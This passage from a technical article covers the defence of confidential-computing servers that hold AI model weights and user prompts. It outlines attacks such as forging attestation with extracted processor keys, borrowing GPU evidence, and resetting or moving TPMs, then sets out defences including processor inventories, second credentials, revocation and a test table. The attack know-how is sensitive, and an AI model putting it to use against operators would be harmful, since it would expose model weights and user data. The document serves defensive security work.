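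No maker has announced a server processor that fixes the memory encryption. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reported that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon. The chip pictured in the article is a Versal, which belongs to a different product line from the EPYC processors that run confidential VMs.

### What this means for different operators

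A company with its own guarded data center can make physical attacks on its machines difficult. The remaining physical risk comes from employees and contractors with access to the racks, and from anyone who handled a server before delivery. But if the company's verifier accepts evidence from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can forge evidence with a key extracted from someone else's server, without entering the data center.

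**A cloud customer** relies on the provider's physical security. The essay lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers. An outsider with an interposer is unlikely to get in, though an insider might. A government could also compel the provider to cooperate. The essay argues that a secret legal order would be easier than a hardware attack, and that the customer might never learn of it.

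The customer also needs to know that machine B really is in the provider's building, which ordinary attestation does not establish. The essay compares what different services offer:

| Where the server runs | Who signs for its location |
|---|---|
| Azure confidential VM | Microsoft, through the virtual TPM's certificate |
| Google Confidential Space | Google, in the attestation token |
| Other Google confidential VMs | Nobody, although Google was reportedly working on it |
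| Amazon Nitro | Amazon, though Nitro does not encrypt memory |
| Rented physical servers from OVH or OpenMetal | Nobody |

Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, so anyone can start it on their own server and get the same measurements. An attestation from a rented OVH server is likewise indistinguishable from one made on a server in an attacker's physical possession.

**A network that accepts machines from strangers** is the most exposed, because an attacker can own one of the machines and work on it for as long as they like. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one Secret Network machine and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validating machines share. A network that runs AI inference on volunteers' servers would put its users' prompts at the same risk.

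Adding operators makes wrong answers easier to catch, because one honest operator running the same job can expose them, but it also makes secrets less safe, because any dishonest operator that holds a secret can leak it. The WireTap team recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary machines become trusted nodes. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had further admission controls or added them.

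### Accepting only known machines

The most effective defence is a list of the individual processors that may receive secrets. Each server processor that supports confidential VMs has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation evidence or in the manufacturer's certificates. At delivery, the owner checks the evidence and records the identifier next to the TPM's endorsement key in the inventory. The key service then refuses evidence from any processor not on the list, even if the measurements are correct.

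Checking the processor's identifier against an inventory works even against a stolen attestation key, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. A forger with a key from their own server can invent the measurements but not the identifier, so they would need a key from a processor in the inventory to pass. The inventory should include GPU identifiers too, since TEE.fail succeeded with evidence from a GPU in another machine.

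A cloud customer often can't keep such a list, because the provider decides which physical machine runs a VM. The customer needs somebody else to vouch for the hardware, and several schemes do this:

- AMD offers registered cloud providers a special signing key, so that a report shows which provider it came from. Only cloud providers can use the scheme.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a statement about an Intel processor. The essay describes the tools as unreleased, but *TEE Anchor*, which is newer, reports that Intel now ships them.
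- *TEE Anchor* uses ordinary certificates for the same purpose and supports Intel, AMD and Arm. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. It is a prototype, and its Arm tests used an emulator.
- The Proof of Cloud alliance keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Members inspect hardware in person and vote on additions, which suits organizations that don't trust one another but is slow.

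All of these rely on the signer's honesty. A certificate shows that an organization claimed a processor on a certain date, but not whether a technician has since opened the case. *TEE Anchor*'s threat model explicitly excludes attackers with access to the organization's own machines.

### Requiring a second credential

An owner can also ask for evidence that does not depend on the processor's attestation key. Machine B already has a TPM that the owner enrolled at delivery. When B's confidential VM requests the key to the weights, the key service can require two signatures over the same temporary public key, one in the processor's report and one from B's TPM. A forger using another machine might produce the first signature but not the second. B provides these signatures only at startup, so the TPM's slowness hardly matters.

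*TEE Anchor* objects that relying on a TPM exposes the owner to flaws in TPMs. This criticism is fair when a design uses only the TPM to establish location. If the key service requires both signatures, a flaw in the TPM defeats only one of the two checks.

The second credential has to be independent of the processor's report. A certificate issued on the basis of that report adds no protection, because an attacker who can forge the report can obtain the certificate too. Even two independent signatures do not stop an attacker who has physical access to B and controls its host, since that attacker can use B's TPM to sign.

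### Revoking a machine

An owner who suspects tampering with a processor should remove it from the list at once. Waiting for Intel or AMD to revoke its key takes longer, because someone has to report the problem first. *TEE Anchor* lets an organization publish its own revocation list, and checking that list added less than a millisecond.

Knowing when to revoke is harder, because an attacker who only copies a key doesn't have to change anything on the machine. Installing an interposer normally means switching the server off, so a server is worth inspecting after an unexplained shutdown or when it comes back from repair.

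Someone may have extracted a second-hand server's key before the current owner bought it. Intel processors have a factory reset that creates a new platform identifier, so endorsements of the old one stop working. The owner should run the reset before adding the machine to the inventory. *TEE Anchor* lists resettable identifiers as future work, so Intel's scheme is the better choice for used Intel hardware.

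Revocation only affects future requests, so the owner also has to replace the machine's secrets, as after a software takeover. Replacing secrets that the whole fleet shares is a lot of work. Giving each server its own identity key and its own key for stored conversations keeps that work small. The model weights can't be made unique to each server in this way, because every copy is the same.

### Physical attacks on TPMs

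A TPM keeps its private keys out of main memory, so the interposers described above do not expose the service key of machine A. When the TPM is a separate chip, somebody who taps the wires between it and the processor can read what it sends, including a disk-encryption key if the software has not encrypted the exchange. Tapping the wires does not expose the service key, because that key never crosses them.

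An attacker who can interfere with the wires may also be able to restart the TPM without restarting the rest of the machine, then feed it the measurements of approved software. The TPM would then sign a quote describing software that the machine never started. The quote would have a genuine signature over false measurements, much as with DDRop.

If the TPM is on a removable module, the attacker can also move it and the key file to another computer and use the service key there. But machine A's next signature then fails because its TPM is gone, so the owner is likely to notice. Copying a private key out of the chip requires a flaw in the TPM or laboratory work on the chip. Even then, the attacker can use the copied key to impersonate only one machine, as long as the issuer checks its inventory.

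### Testing against forged evidence

An engineer can test these defences without a stolen key by using a spare server of the same model as machine B that runs the approved image but is missing from the inventory. The server produces evidence much like a forger's, with a genuine signature and the right measurements. As before, the key service should hold only a test key.

| Request | Expected result | What it means if the result differs |
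|---|---|---|
| Machine B with its own TPM | Key released | The later refusals prove nothing |
| The spare server | Refused | A key from any processor of this kind could unlock the weights |
| Machine B without a TPM signature | Refused | The second credential is optional |
| Machine B with a signature from machine C's TPM | Refused | The two credentials can come from different machines |
| Machine B with evidence from the spare server's GPU | Refused | Borrowed GPU evidence passes |
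| Machine B after the owner revokes its processor | Refused | The key service is using an old revocation list |

The engineer should repeat the last request until the first refusal and note how long it took. During that time, a machine known to be compromised could still collect secrets.
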